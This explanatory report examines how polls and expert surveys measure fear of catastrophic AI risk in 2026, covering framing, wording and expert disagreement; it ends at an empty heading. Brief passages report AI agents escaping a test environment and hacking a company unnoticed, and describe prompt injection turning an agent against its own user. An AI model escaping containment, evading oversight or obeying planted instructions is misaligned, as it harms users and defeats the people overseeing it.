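# How the public and experts see catastrophic risk from advanced AI, and what shapes the questions they ask

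## What is being measured: kinds of AI risk, audiences and framing

Catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the chance that AI systems cause harm on the scale of a society or the whole world. The worst kind, existential risk, is the chance that humanity dies out or suffers a comparably severe and permanent loss of control over its own future. Pollsters, academic researchers and people who brief lawmakers have all studied how others view these risks. When their results seem to conflict, it is often because they measured different things. One study may measure worry and another perceived likelihood, one may cover robots and another jobs, or the "experts" in two surveys may have little in common.

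### Four dangers that people merge

The word "catastrophic" describes the size of a harm but doesn't specify its cause. A person who hears "AI risk" may have any of four kinds of risk in mind. Loss of control is harm from AI systems that act against the intentions of the people responsible for them. Its extreme form usually involves superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Misuse is the deliberate use of AI to hurt others, for example by running scams or writing malicious code. Military use is the use of AI by armed forces, above all in autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human deciding each attack. Everyday harms include losing a job to automation and believing misinformation.

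The kinds of AI risk overlap. If an autonomous weapon malfunctioned and fired on the unit that launched it, the accident would be both military use and loss of control, and someone who tells a pollster that they fear "killer robots" could mean either. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes prompt injection, a real technique that involves both misuse and loss of control. An attacker hides instructions in a website or a database, and an AI agent, meaning a system that acts with little human oversight, reads them and then works against its own user. The attacker has misused the system, but the user sees a system that no longer obeys. The same report describes state-associated hackers using general-purpose AI in their operations, which is misuse from the victim's side and perhaps something close to military use from the sponsor's. Fake intimate images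 are both misuse and an everyday harm to the person pictured. Loss of control also has a mild everyday version, as when an agent exposes a user's private photograph by passing it to an outside tool.

Specialists divide the risks differently. Bengio and colleagues sort them into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, which include effects on the labour market. They reserve the phrase "loss of control" for scenarios in which systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. The leaked photograph would go under "reliability" instead. Misinformation falls under both malicious use and malfunctions, because false content comes from manipulators and from chatbots that make things up. Biological and chemical weapons come under malicious use, but autonomous weapons have no heading of their own, and the first edition, the *International AI Safety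 Report* (2025), expressly left them to other forums. The newer *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) lists "Information Integrity Risks" separately from "Misuse and Criminal Risks". Surveys that treat misinformation as a separate risk will not produce numbers comparable with those from surveys that include it in misuse.

The risks also differ in the evidence behind them. Researchers can count incidents of fraud and cyberattacks. For risks that depend on future capabilities, Bengio and colleagues, working from evidence published before December 2025, had to rely on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. They found that experts disagree about whether extinction is plausible. A survey respondent may well know a victim of an AI-assisted scam, but has to accept an argument to worry about an irrecoverable loss of control.

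### Who the audiences are, and who counts as an expert

Four audiences matter here. The first is the general public, which in practice means a sample of some country's adults. The second is AI researchers, who build or study AI systems, mostly in universities and companies. The third is people who study AI safety, a much smaller group that overlaps with AI researchers and works specifically on preventing serious harm from AI. The fourth is lawmakers and their staff. Staff are included because they read documents and take meetings on a lawmaker's behalf.

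"Expert" can mean almost anyone in the middle two groups, and sometimes people outside both. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, emailed 1,090 people and got 111 answers. Participants needed a year of postgraduate experience in a machine-learning role or one peer-reviewed paper. About 66 percent of respondents were academics, 16 percent worked in industry and 9 percent (at most ten people) were safety researchers. Most of the safety researchers came through a single fellowship programme in Cambridge. The large AI Impacts survey, by contrast, drew on thousands of authors at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. The experts behind the *International AI Safety Report* include government nominees and the economist Daron Acemoglu.

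The average "expert" view depends on which experts are surveyed. Field had respondents rate the statement that catastrophic risks from AI are generally overstated, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57, so including more safety researchers would have lowered the overall average. Safety researchers know the arguments for concern better than the others do, but people also choose that career because they already find the arguments convincing. Field's survey cannot separate the effect of knowing the arguments from the effect of this self-selection.

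### Two kinds of framing

Framing is the choice of how to describe something. Druckman (2001), in *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence*, distinguishes two kinds that scholars had often treated as the same. Equivalency framing puts logically identical information in different words. Emphasis framing describes an issue so that one aspect stands out.

The standard example of equivalence framing comes from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981). Tversky and Kahneman asked students at Stanford University and the University of British Columbia to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that would kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes against it. One group read the programmes' outcomes described as lives saved, and a separate group read them described as deaths.

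| Wording | Certain option | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved (152 respondents) | 200 people live: 72% chose this | 1/3 chance that all 600 live, 2/3 chance that nobody does: 28% |
| Deaths (155 respondents) | 400 people die: 22% chose this | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 do: 78% |

Both rows describe the same two programmes, since 400 people die if 200 of the 600 live. The gamble also saves 200 people on average, because a third of 600 is 200. Yet support for the certain option fell by 50 percentage points when the wording changed.

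Tversky and Kahneman explain this by a shift in the reference point, the outcome that people treat as neutral. People who read "saved" compare the outcome with everyone dying and count each survivor as a gain, while people who read "die" compare it with nobody dying and count each death as a loss. In their account, each additional gain or loss feels smaller than the one before. Saving 600 people does not feel three times as good as saving 200, so people prefer saving 200 for certain to a one-in-three chance of saving 600. Similarly, 600 deaths do not feel one and a half times as bad as 400, so people would rather gamble than accept 400 deaths for certain. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians, which makes it hard to attribute to ignorance.

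For AI, an equivalent pair might be "a 5 percent chance that AI wipes out humanity" and "a 95 percent chance that it does not". Surveys can also show question-wording effects, which are differences in answers caused by how a question or its answer options are phrased. Druckman cites American polls from the mid-1970s in which 44 to 48 percent would "not allow" a Communist to give a speech, while only about 22 percent would "forbid" it. Druckman counts such an effect as equivalence framing only where the two wordings are equivalent. Asking about "regulating" AI in one poll and "pausing" it in another would fail that test, because those are different policies.

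The best-known account of emphasis framing is Entman (1993), *Framing*, although the term came later. Entman defines framing as selecting some aspects of a situation and making them more salient, meaning more noticeable, meaningful or memorable. A frame can define a problem, name its cause, make a moral judgement and suggest a remedy, though it need not do all four. In his example, American foreign news during the cold war presented civil wars as the problem and communist rebels as the cause, condemned atheistic aggression, and offered American support for the other side as the remedy.

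The scheme also applies to AI. Presenting AI as a race between rival states suggests who is to blame and what to do, such as signing a treaty or increasing a budget. Presenting it as software that its own makers do not understand suggests a different culprit and probably a safety test. Both descriptions could be true. Entman stresses that frames work as much through what they leave out as through what they include, and that they can fail because people hold on to ideas they already had.

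Whether responding to a frame is a mistake depends on the kind of frame. Someone who prefers the certain programme under one wording and the gamble under the other has contradicted themselves. Entman also cites research on AIDS policy in which a majority supported the rights of people with AIDS when the survey question stressed civil liberties, and supported mandatory testing when it stressed public health. The two questions raised different relevant considerations, and weighing them differently is not obviously irrational. Druckman concludes that people mostly use frames competently. So when a new description of AI risk changes opinion, the audience may have been manipulated or may have learned something, and the size of the shift alone does not show which.

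### Concern, probability, priority and salience

Even when the danger, audience and wording are fixed, a survey can measure at least four things. Concern is how worried a person is. Estimated probability is how likely they think the outcome is. Priority is how much attention or money they think the problem deserves compared with other problems. Salience is how readily the risk comes to a person's mind, and the best way to measure it is to let people name risks in their own words. These unprompted answers differ from prompted ones, which people choose from a list. Question format also affects how people report priority. A forced choice, which makes people pick one of several options, produces a ranking, whereas separate ratings let someone call everything very important.

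Probability is the hardest of the four to answer off the cuff. Bengio, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, splits the estimate into steps, each of which assumes that regulation does not change in any relevant way:

- A: within ten years people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a price that a midsize company can afford.
- B: given A, someone will deliberately give such an AI a catastrophic goal. This is misuse.
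- C: given A, someone will instruct it in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, with harmful goals of its own. This is loss of control.
- D: even if A happens and then B or C, existing defences will prevent the catastrophe.

The overall risk is then approximately

P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D)).

The square bracket is the chance that at least one of B and C happens, treating them as independent, which they may not be. With invented values of 50 percent for A, 20 percent each for B and C, and 90 percent for D, the bracket comes to 36 percent and the total to 1.8 percent. If trust in the defences drops from 90 to 50 percent, the total rises to 9 percent. A respondent who has to give one number on the spot would need to do a similar calculation in their head, and most people presumably don't.

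Someone who accepts the 1.8 percent may still agree with Bengio that a small probability deserves attention when the harm would be very large, and so want governments to treat the problem as urgent. She may not feel anxious about it from day to day, and if an interviewer asks her to name a danger of AI, she might say "scams" because her father recently got a fraudulent call. She scores high on priority and low on the other three. Her neighbour, who has just seen a frightening film, could score high on concern and salience but still rank AI well below hospital waiting times.

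In Field's survey, 77 percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent agreed that such risks are generally overstated. Those shares add up to 120 percent, so if everyone rated both statements, at least a fifth of the sample agreed with both. The two views are compatible, because someone can think that a danger deserves professional attention and also that people exaggerate it.

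### The one-sentence statement of 2023

The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, released its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* in May 2023, and the sentence appears repeatedly in later surveys and briefings. It reads in part, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and places that risk alongside other dangers to whole societies, such as pandemics and nuclear war.

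The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI is a claim about priority. It gives no probability or date and does not specify whether extinction would come through misuse or loss of control, so people with very different estimates could sign it. The headline of the accompanying *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) went further and put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War", which is easy to read as a comparison of size or likelihood. Agreeing with the statement as quoted in a survey is therefore different from agreeing with a briefing's paraphrase of the headline.

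The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but no leaders from Meta. The organisation labelled some of them "AI Scientists" and the rest "Other Notable Figures". Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, was in the first group, while OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, was in the second, along with the US congressman Ted Lieu. The Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) raised the question of whether the warning was a marketing ploy, given how many company executives had signed it. The declared purpose was to open up discussion and publicise the growing number of experts who take the most severe risks seriously. A list of signatures can serve that purpose, but it cannot show what share of experts agree, because the signatories are self-selected and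 may differ from those who did not sign.

### Why a question from an audience is weaker evidence

The same problem is worse with the questions people ask at talks and briefings. Suppose 200 people attend a talk and eight ask questions, five of them about jobs. The speaker may conclude that the audience cared mostly about jobs, although 195 people never mentioned the subject. Those who speak up probably differ from those who stay silent, perhaps in confidence, prior knowledge or how strongly they disagree. Surveys also miss people, and nine in ten of those Field emailed did not reply. But Field knew how many people had received the invitation, and respondents rated the same statements.

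People who ask questions are also reacting to what they have just heard. Druckman recounts an old poll that asked Americans whether the United States should let Communist reporters come in and send home the news as they saw it. Thirty-six percent said yes, but 73 percent did when the pollsters first asked whether a Communist country should let American reporters do the same. A talk gives people much more to react to than a single question does, so an audience that has spent half an hour on engineered viruses will tend to ask about them. Questions influence each other as well. Entman warns that one participant in a focus group can lead the rest, and the first person at the microphone is in much the same position.

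A question doesn't have to express a belief either. "Why can't we just switch it off?" might come from someone who thinks the danger is silly, someone frightened who hopes we can, or someone who noticed that the speaker skipped the point. Field put nearly the same idea to respondents as a statement, that we can always turn off AIs that behave badly, and 35 percent agreed. The researcher knows from a rating which side each person is on, while a speaker taking a question from the audience has to guess.

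## What the public says in opinion polls

Opinion polls avoid two weaknesses of audience questions, because the pollster decides whom to approach and everyone answers the same question. The results still vary widely. Between mid-September and mid-October 2026, 73 percent of Americans in one poll were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, 63 percent in another saw at least a moderate risk that it would destroy humanity, and 33 percent in a third saw a high risk of extinction. Opinion is unlikely to have shifted that much within a month. The pollsters asked different questions, and most of the gap disappears when one looks only at comparable results.

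### The news before the polls

The autumn polls followed a run of alarming news. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a controlled environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Neither company knew at first, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that on 8 September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, his previous employer, was acting responsibly.

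Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* attributes much of the uproar to Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic and publicly backed Coxon. Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within ten years at more than 10 percent and said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. On 12 September Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The next day Public First, a London research firm, began interviewing Americans for Politico.

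Many respondents already had AI risk in mind. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, 69 percent said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown. People who have just read about extinction will easily think of it when a pollster asks, which may raise their concern for a few weeks without changing their long-term beliefs.

### How many Americans fear extinction

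The 73 percent comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September. Quinnipiac asked how concerned people were that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. Thirty-eight percent were very concerned, 35 percent somewhat concerned, 14 percent not so concerned and 11 percent not concerned at all. Because the question is about worry over something that "could potentially" happen, someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand can honestly answer "somewhat concerned", just as people worry about a relative's flight without expecting it to crash.

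Public First instead asked about the size of the risk, interviewing 2,064 adults online from 13 to 15 September. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17 percent called it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20 percent called the risk significant and 26 percent called it moderate, a total of 63 percent. The scale has no numbers, and one person might call Hubinger's "more than 10 percent" a moderate risk while another calls it significant, so the answers can't be converted into an average probability.

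"Almost certain" is a less ambiguous answer, and a striking number of adults, one in six, chose it. Some of them presumably expect AI to destroy humanity. Others may have picked the top of the scale to show that they are alarmed, or angry with AI companies. About half of the sample thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe their own warnings, while 26 percent thought the warnings were marketing.

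The 33 percent comes from the newest of these polls, which Ipsos ran for ABC News and the Washington Post from 9 to 13 October (ABC News, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 2026). Respondents judged several possible consequences of the growth of AI, and a third saw a "high risk" of human extinction. According to the method note in The Pulse of NH's reprint of the article, the sample was 2,545 adults from a probability-based panel, which Ipsos recruits by random selection instead of letting people sign up.

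If one counts only the strong answers in each poll, the results nearly agree:

| Poll | Strong answers | With the next milder answer |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Very concerned: 38% | Very or somewhat concerned: 73% |
| Politico/Public First | Almost certain or significant risk: 37% | Almost certain, significant or moderate risk: 63% |
| ABC/Washington Post/Ipsos | High risk: 33% | No comparable figure |

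Two of the three headline numbers include people who gave a middling answer, who account for 35 points in one poll and 26 in the other. The close match in the second column is partly coincidence, because worry is different from perceived likelihood, and "threaten human survival" is milder than "destroy humanity". Still, it seems that in the autumn of 2026 about a third of American adults took extinction from AI very seriously, and roughly another third considered it a real worry or a moderate risk.

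Democrats and Republicans differ on the risk, though less than they do on many American issues. In the Politico poll, 70 percent of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 60 percent of Donald Trump's. Ipsos found a wider gap, with 40 percent of Democrats and 24 percent of Republicans seeing a high risk.

### Humans or autonomous agents

Quinnipiac also asked people which concerned them more, humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents harming humanity, which is in effect a choice between misuse and loss of control. Fifty-two percent were more concerned about humans using AI, and 33 percent about autonomous agents. Another 12 percent gave no opinion, and 2 percent volunteered that there would be no harm to humanity.

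The 33 percent is compatible with the 73 percent because it comes from a forced choice, which shows which of two dangers worries people more but not how much either worries them. A woman who is very worried about autonomous agents and slightly more worried about terrorists with AI tools belongs to both the 73 percent and the 52 percent. The 33 percent excludes her even though she fears rogue AI. A man who is barely concerned about either danger, but finds human criminals a little more believable, gives the same forced-choice answer as she does.

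CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults, conducted from 16 to 18 September, that had people rate each risk separately instead of choosing between them. Most people worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and an even larger majority worried that people would use the models to harm others.

One likely reason is that misuse is the more familiar danger. Quinnipiac's first option, "AI being used by humans to do harm to humanity," is also broad. It could bring to mind a bioterrorist, a government that spies on its citizens, or perhaps even an employer who replaces staff with software. Some of the 52 percent may have been thinking of everyday harms rather than a catastrophe.

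### Pausing, slowing down and stopping

Answers to questions about what to do are similarly puzzling. Public First gave people two positions, each with a reason. Forty-eight percent agreed that AI is "good enough" and that developers should pause to reduce the risks, while 31 percent wanted development to continue because advanced AI could bring significant benefits. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) adds that 22 percent did not know. Quinnipiac offered four positions and asked which came closest to people's views. Thirty percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47 percent wanted them to slow down. The other 23 percent chose one of the two remaining options or gave no answer.

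Support for halting AI did not necessarily fall from 48 to 30 percent in two weeks. Someone who wants development to go more slowly has no suitable answer in Public First's question, and has to decide whether a pause or carrying on is closer, or else say "don't know". The two results fit together if about four in ten of these people settle for the pause:

- The 30 percent who want to stop choose the pause, and 18 of the 47 points for slowing down join them. That makes 48 percent.
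- The other 29 points for slowing down, plus Quinnipiac's remaining 23 percent, make 52 percent. In Public First's poll 53 percent chose to continue or did not know.

This is only arithmetic on two different samples, but it shows that the same public could have given both answers. The reasons attached to the answers probably matter too. A person who picks "good enough" may be content with the chatbot they have and see no point in a better one, whether or not they fear extinction.

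A question with two options shows which side people take when there is no middle course, as in a referendum on a ban, while one with four options shows how far they would ideally go, which is closer to what a legislator drafting a bill would want to know. A poll that month by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC asked about the speed of development without proposing any policy. It surveyed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September, using another probability-based panel, and Boston 25 News reported the results.

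| Poll in September 2026 | What people had to judge | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Politico/Public First | Whether to pause or continue | 48% pause, 31% continue |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Whether slowing AI development would be good or bad | 55% good, 13% bad |
| AP-NORC | Whether AI is developing too fast | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Which of four policies comes closest to their view | 30% stop for now, 47% slow down |

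In every row, more people want AI development to slow down than want it to continue at its current speed or faster. CBS News found that very few Americans wanted to stop AI completely. This is compatible with Quinnipiac's 30 percent because Quinnipiac's wording described stopping "until their safety can be evaluated." Such a stop is nominally temporary, and a respondent may imagine a delay of months.

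Americans also want to stay ahead of China, but the polls differ on how much. In the CBS survey, most people thought the United States must develop AI faster than China. In the AP-NORC poll, slightly under half called competing with China extremely or very important. But when Reuters/Ipsos asked people to choose, 73 percent said it was more important to develop AI safely and responsibly, and 23 percent said it was more important to stay ahead of the rest of the world. Fox News had found a similar split the year before. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that eight in ten registered voters favoured a careful approach and two in ten favoured rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China.

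Those large majorities are weaker evidence than they look, because hardly anyone wants to be on record against "safely and responsibly" and respondents give up nothing by agreeing with it. Quinnipiac's question about independent safety standards is a slightly harder test because it mentions a drawback. Eighty-six percent supported requiring AI companies to meet such standards "even if it slows down AI development". A still harder question would mention a drawback that affects the respondent personally, such as a delayed medicine.

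### Extinction beside jobs, privacy and misinformation

The ABC poll offers the most direct comparison between extinction and other concerns, because people rated several dangers on the same scale. Seventy-three percent saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, 65 percent that it would eliminate many jobs, 62 percent that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions without it, and 54 percent that it would increase economic inequality. Extinction ranked last of the five, at 33 percent.

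That ranking shows how likely people think each harm is. The AP-NORC poll comes closer to measuring priority. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting the country's workers. This puts loss of control level with jobs, although "under human control" is vague enough to cover a faulty chatbot as well as a superintelligence.

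For privacy, misinformation and the environment one has to turn to polls with different scales. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 1,320 adults between 16 June and 19 July. They said what effect they expected AI to have over the next ten years on various areas of life, and these shares expected a negative one:

- personal privacy and data security: 69 percent
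- children's safety online: 61 percent
- employment and jobs: 58 percent
- accuracy of news and information online: 51 percent
- environmental protection: 48 percent

Annenberg did not ask about extinction, but both it and the ABC poll asked about jobs. In the ABC poll, about half as many people saw a high risk of extinction as saw a high risk to jobs. If that ratio held in the Annenberg survey, extinction would rank below all five of Annenberg's areas. Other polls at least show the same top concerns. *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) describes a Fox News poll in which 63 percent of voters thought that AI hurts privacy and 56 percent thought that it hurts job creation.

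For a much bigger survey, Anthropic (2026) commissioned YouGov to question 51,993 people aged 16 and over between 1 November and 11 December 2025, before the incidents of the following summer. Respondents saw a list of 20 possible harms, flagged those that concerned them personally and then rated how worried they were. Job loss worried 64 percent, "cognitive dependency" (people becoming unable to think for themselves) 56 percent, and misinformation 52 percent. Criminal use, surveillance and terrorism all ranked above AI "going rogue". Only the top three harms worried a majority, and every harm worried at least a quarter of people, so the figure for "going rogue" must lie between 25 and 50 percent.

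Anthropic has an interest in these results because it sells AI models and used the same announcement to promote its own proposals for regulating them. The direction of any bias is hard to guess, since a calm public is good for sales but a worried one is good for the proposals. YouGov did the interviewing, and Anthropic published some unflattering numbers, including that only 15 percent trust AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. But Anthropic set a low threshold for "worried", counting anyone who gave any of the five ratings except the lowest. The sample of 52,000 keeps the margin of error to 0.6 percentage points and allows comparisons between states, where job loss ranked first everywhere, but a large sample doesn't correct percentages inflated by a lenient threshold.

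Chapman University's yearly survey of American fears ranks fears about AI alongside unrelated ones. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reports that AI harming the political process ranked third in 2026 and AI hurting the economy seventh. Corrupt government officials ranked first, as they do every year. The two AI fears were in the top ten for the first time, but this does not show that fear of AI rose, because 2026 was also the first year the researchers asked specifically about AI, according to Gazzetta's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*, a Greek report on the same survey.

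These rankings all come from asking people to rate each issue separately. A stricter test is to ask people to name only the couple of issues that matter most to them, and few then name AI. The magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Jain (2026) reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 27 percent thought it likely that AI would make humanity extinct, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their top two issues. Twenty-five percent of all those polled thought extinction likely but did not name AI.

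If 27 percent of voters expect extinction and 25 percent expect it without naming AI among their top issues, only about 2 percent both expect it and name AI. So roughly two-thirds of the 6 percent who name AI don't think extinction likely and must have some other reason, perhaps jobs or electricity bills. Rounding makes that fraction uncertain, but concern about extinction was clearly not the main reason AI was a political priority in June.

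The headline's "don't care" goes too far. Respondents had only two places to fill, and the cost of living and health care competed for them. A person might also care about extinction but believe that no politician can do anything about it. Many of the 27 percent may hold the belief that extinction is likely only loosely. A survey that doesn't ask about confidence counts people who have never acted on that belief together with those who lie awake worrying about it.

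### Whether the news changed people's minds

Pollsters can show a trend only by repeating a question word for word. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports the longest run among these polls, which goes back to 2023, the year after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. It found that 63 percent of voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, a share that had stayed largely the same over that time.

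Attitudes to AI itself have worsened. In April 2025, 44 percent of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives. By March 2026 the figure was 55 percent, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Over the same period, the share who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56 to 70 percent. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who say they are angry about AI rose from 19 percent in late 2024 to 30 percent in August 2026.

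Repeated poll questions give little evidence that the hacking incident, Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay frightened people in the autumn of 2026, though they may well have done. When Quinnipiac asked again in September about AI's effect on daily life, 53 percent expected more harm than good, two points fewer than in March. Reuters/Ipsos did record a rise in the share who thought AI was having a negative impact on society, from 36 percent in August to 39 percent in September. But each poll had a margin of error of 3 points, which makes the margin on the difference about 4 points, so chance alone could produce a rise of that size.

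These questions are about AI in general, and fear of extinction may have risen while the general mood stayed the same. The 73 and 63 percent figures don't show whether this happened, because there are no earlier results for either question in the same wording. Quinnipiac's March release included no results on human survival. Pollsters tend to add such questions when a subject is already in the news, so nobody knows how concerned people were before.

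An older poll with different wording can't serve as a baseline either. In October 2025, according to SmarterArticles, YouGov found that 53 percent of 1,770 adults thought AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. Eight months later, The Argument's poll found that 27 percent thought extinction was likely. Both polls predate the summer's incidents. The ABC poll's 33 percent in October 2026 looks like a sharp fall in fear compared with the YouGov figure, but a modest rise compared with The Argument's.

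Annenberg interviewed the same 1,241 people twice in 2026, in February or March and again in June or July, so it could track changes in individuals' views. Between the two waves, opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49 to 61 percent, far more than chance would explain. The share who expected AI to be bad for the country slipped from 42 to 40 percent, which is within the margin of error. Almost all of the second wave took place before news of the hack came out. Americans evidently turned against this part of the AI industry over more local concerns, and Axios likewise notes that jobs, power bills and data centres had soured them on AI long before September.

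To isolate the effect of the news, a pollster would have needed to ask the same people about extinction before and after it, and to compare those who followed the story with similar people who missed it. Even that would be imperfect, because people who follow AI news differ from people who don't.

### Germany and Russia

Fear of catastrophic AI is also common in Germany. In November 2026 the German digital industry association Bitkom published a representative survey of 1,006 people aged 16 and over. According to etailment's *KI-Sicherheit* (2026), 49 percent feared that an AI acting on its own could wipe out humanity, and 80 percent saw AI in the wrong hands as a danger to humanity. As in the American polls, more people feared misuse than loss of control, although the comparison is unequal because endangering humanity is a lesser harm than wiping it out.

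Fifty-six percent of the same Germans saw AI as more of an opportunity than a risk for humanity, so some of that majority must also fear that it could wipe humanity out. Ninety-two percent wanted every AI system to have an emergency off switch. Like "safely and responsibly", an off switch is hard to object to, unless a respondent knows that some researchers doubt whether it would work on a very capable system.

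In Russia, the pollster Russian Field and the popular-science outlet Naked Science surveyed 1,800 adults online from 3 to 6 November 2026. They asked whether fears that AI might escape human control were justified or exaggerated. Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026) reports that 18 percent called the fears definitely justified, 41 percent called them rather justified, 31 percent thought them exaggerated and 10 percent could not say. (The first two groups add up to 59 percent, although the newspaper writes "more than 60 percent".) The question doesn't specify what harm would follow from losing control, so someone who imagines a power cut and someone who imagines extinction may both answer "justified". It also asks people to judge other people's fears, which they can call justified without sharing them.

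These polls can't be used to rank countries by how afraid people are, because the questions differed. Bitkom's 49 percent in Germany comes from a question about humanity being wiped out, while Quinnipiac's 73 percent comes from one about a potential threat to its survival. Comparisons within a country are safer, and in both Germany and Russia older people were more fearful. In Germany 61 percent of those aged 65 and over feared that AI could wipe out humanity, against 34 percent of those under 30. In Russia 68 percent of those over 60 thought the fears were justified, against 49 percent of those under 30.

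American polls show the opposite pattern on broader questions. Sixty-five percent of Americans under 30 told Ipsos that AI is bad for society, compared with 53 percent of those aged 40 and over. Young Americans may be thinking of harms other than extinction, such as job losses. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 81 percent of the youngest generation expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, a higher share than in any older group.

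## What AI experts say, and where they differ from the public

Pollsters seldom ask the public for the probability of an AI catastrophe, but several research groups have asked AI researchers for one. In January 2024, news outlets reported that researchers see a 5 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity. The number comes from a survey by AI Impacts, a research project in Berkeley, California. The researchers who answered it disagree far more than a single figure suggests.

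### Where the 5 percent comes from

In the autumn of 2023, AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 people who had recently published in six leading AI conferences and journals. Of those it contacted, 2,778 (15 percent) took part. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1,321 of them answered the main question on extinction, which was how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power for the human species. The median answer was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent.

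An invented example shows how the mean can be three times the median. Suppose seven researchers answer 0, 1, 2, 5, 10, 25 and 70 percent. The median is 5 percent, the middle answer, with three answers below it and three above. The answers add up to 113, so the mean is about 16 percent. If the most worried researcher had said 14 instead of 70, the mean would have been about 8 percent and the median would still have been 5.

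The real answers were lopsided in the same way, because nobody can answer below zero but a few people give very high numbers. The median is the better guide to what a typical researcher thinks. The mean may be reasonable for pooling everyone's judgement into one estimate, since a researcher who says 70 percent may know something others don't. Neither number describes a consensus, as the middle half of the answers alone spanned 19 percentage points.

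Grace and colleagues also asked nearly all respondents to assume that "high-level machine intelligence", machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, will exist at some point. Respondents then divided 100 percent probability among possible long-run effects on humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. The median probability for extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction, was again 5 percent, and the mean was 9 percent. Sixty-eight percent of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, yet nearly half of this group still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance. Among those who thought bad outcomes more likely, more than half gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5 percent chance. Many researchers seem to be both hopeful and worried, so sorting them into optimists and doomsayers makes little sense.

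The median probability that researchers give to extremely bad outcomes has hardly moved since the first AI Impacts survey, in 2016. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a median of 5 percent for that survey, and the main extinction question produced a median of 5 percent in both 2022 and 2023. The median stayed the same between those last two surveys even though the date by which researchers gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance of being feasible moved from 2060 to 2047. Perhaps researchers think the date makes little difference to the danger. Or perhaps they write "5 percent" to mean "unlikely, but not negligible", in which case their beliefs could shift quite a bit without changing the number.

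AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 and published the results as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania gives figures from a December 2024 survey, probably the same one. A quarter of the researchers put the chance of extinction or extreme disempowerment at 1 percent or less, the median was 10 percent, and a quarter said 25 percent or more.

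The December 2024 median of 10 percent may not reflect a change in opinion. It is double the 2023 median for AI Impacts' main question, but in 2023 AI Impacts also gave some respondents a variant about extinction caused by humans' inability to control AI, and their median was already 10 percent. If the December 2024 figure is for the main question rather than the variant, the typical researcher became noticeably more worried within about a year.

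### Whether the survey presupposes the threat

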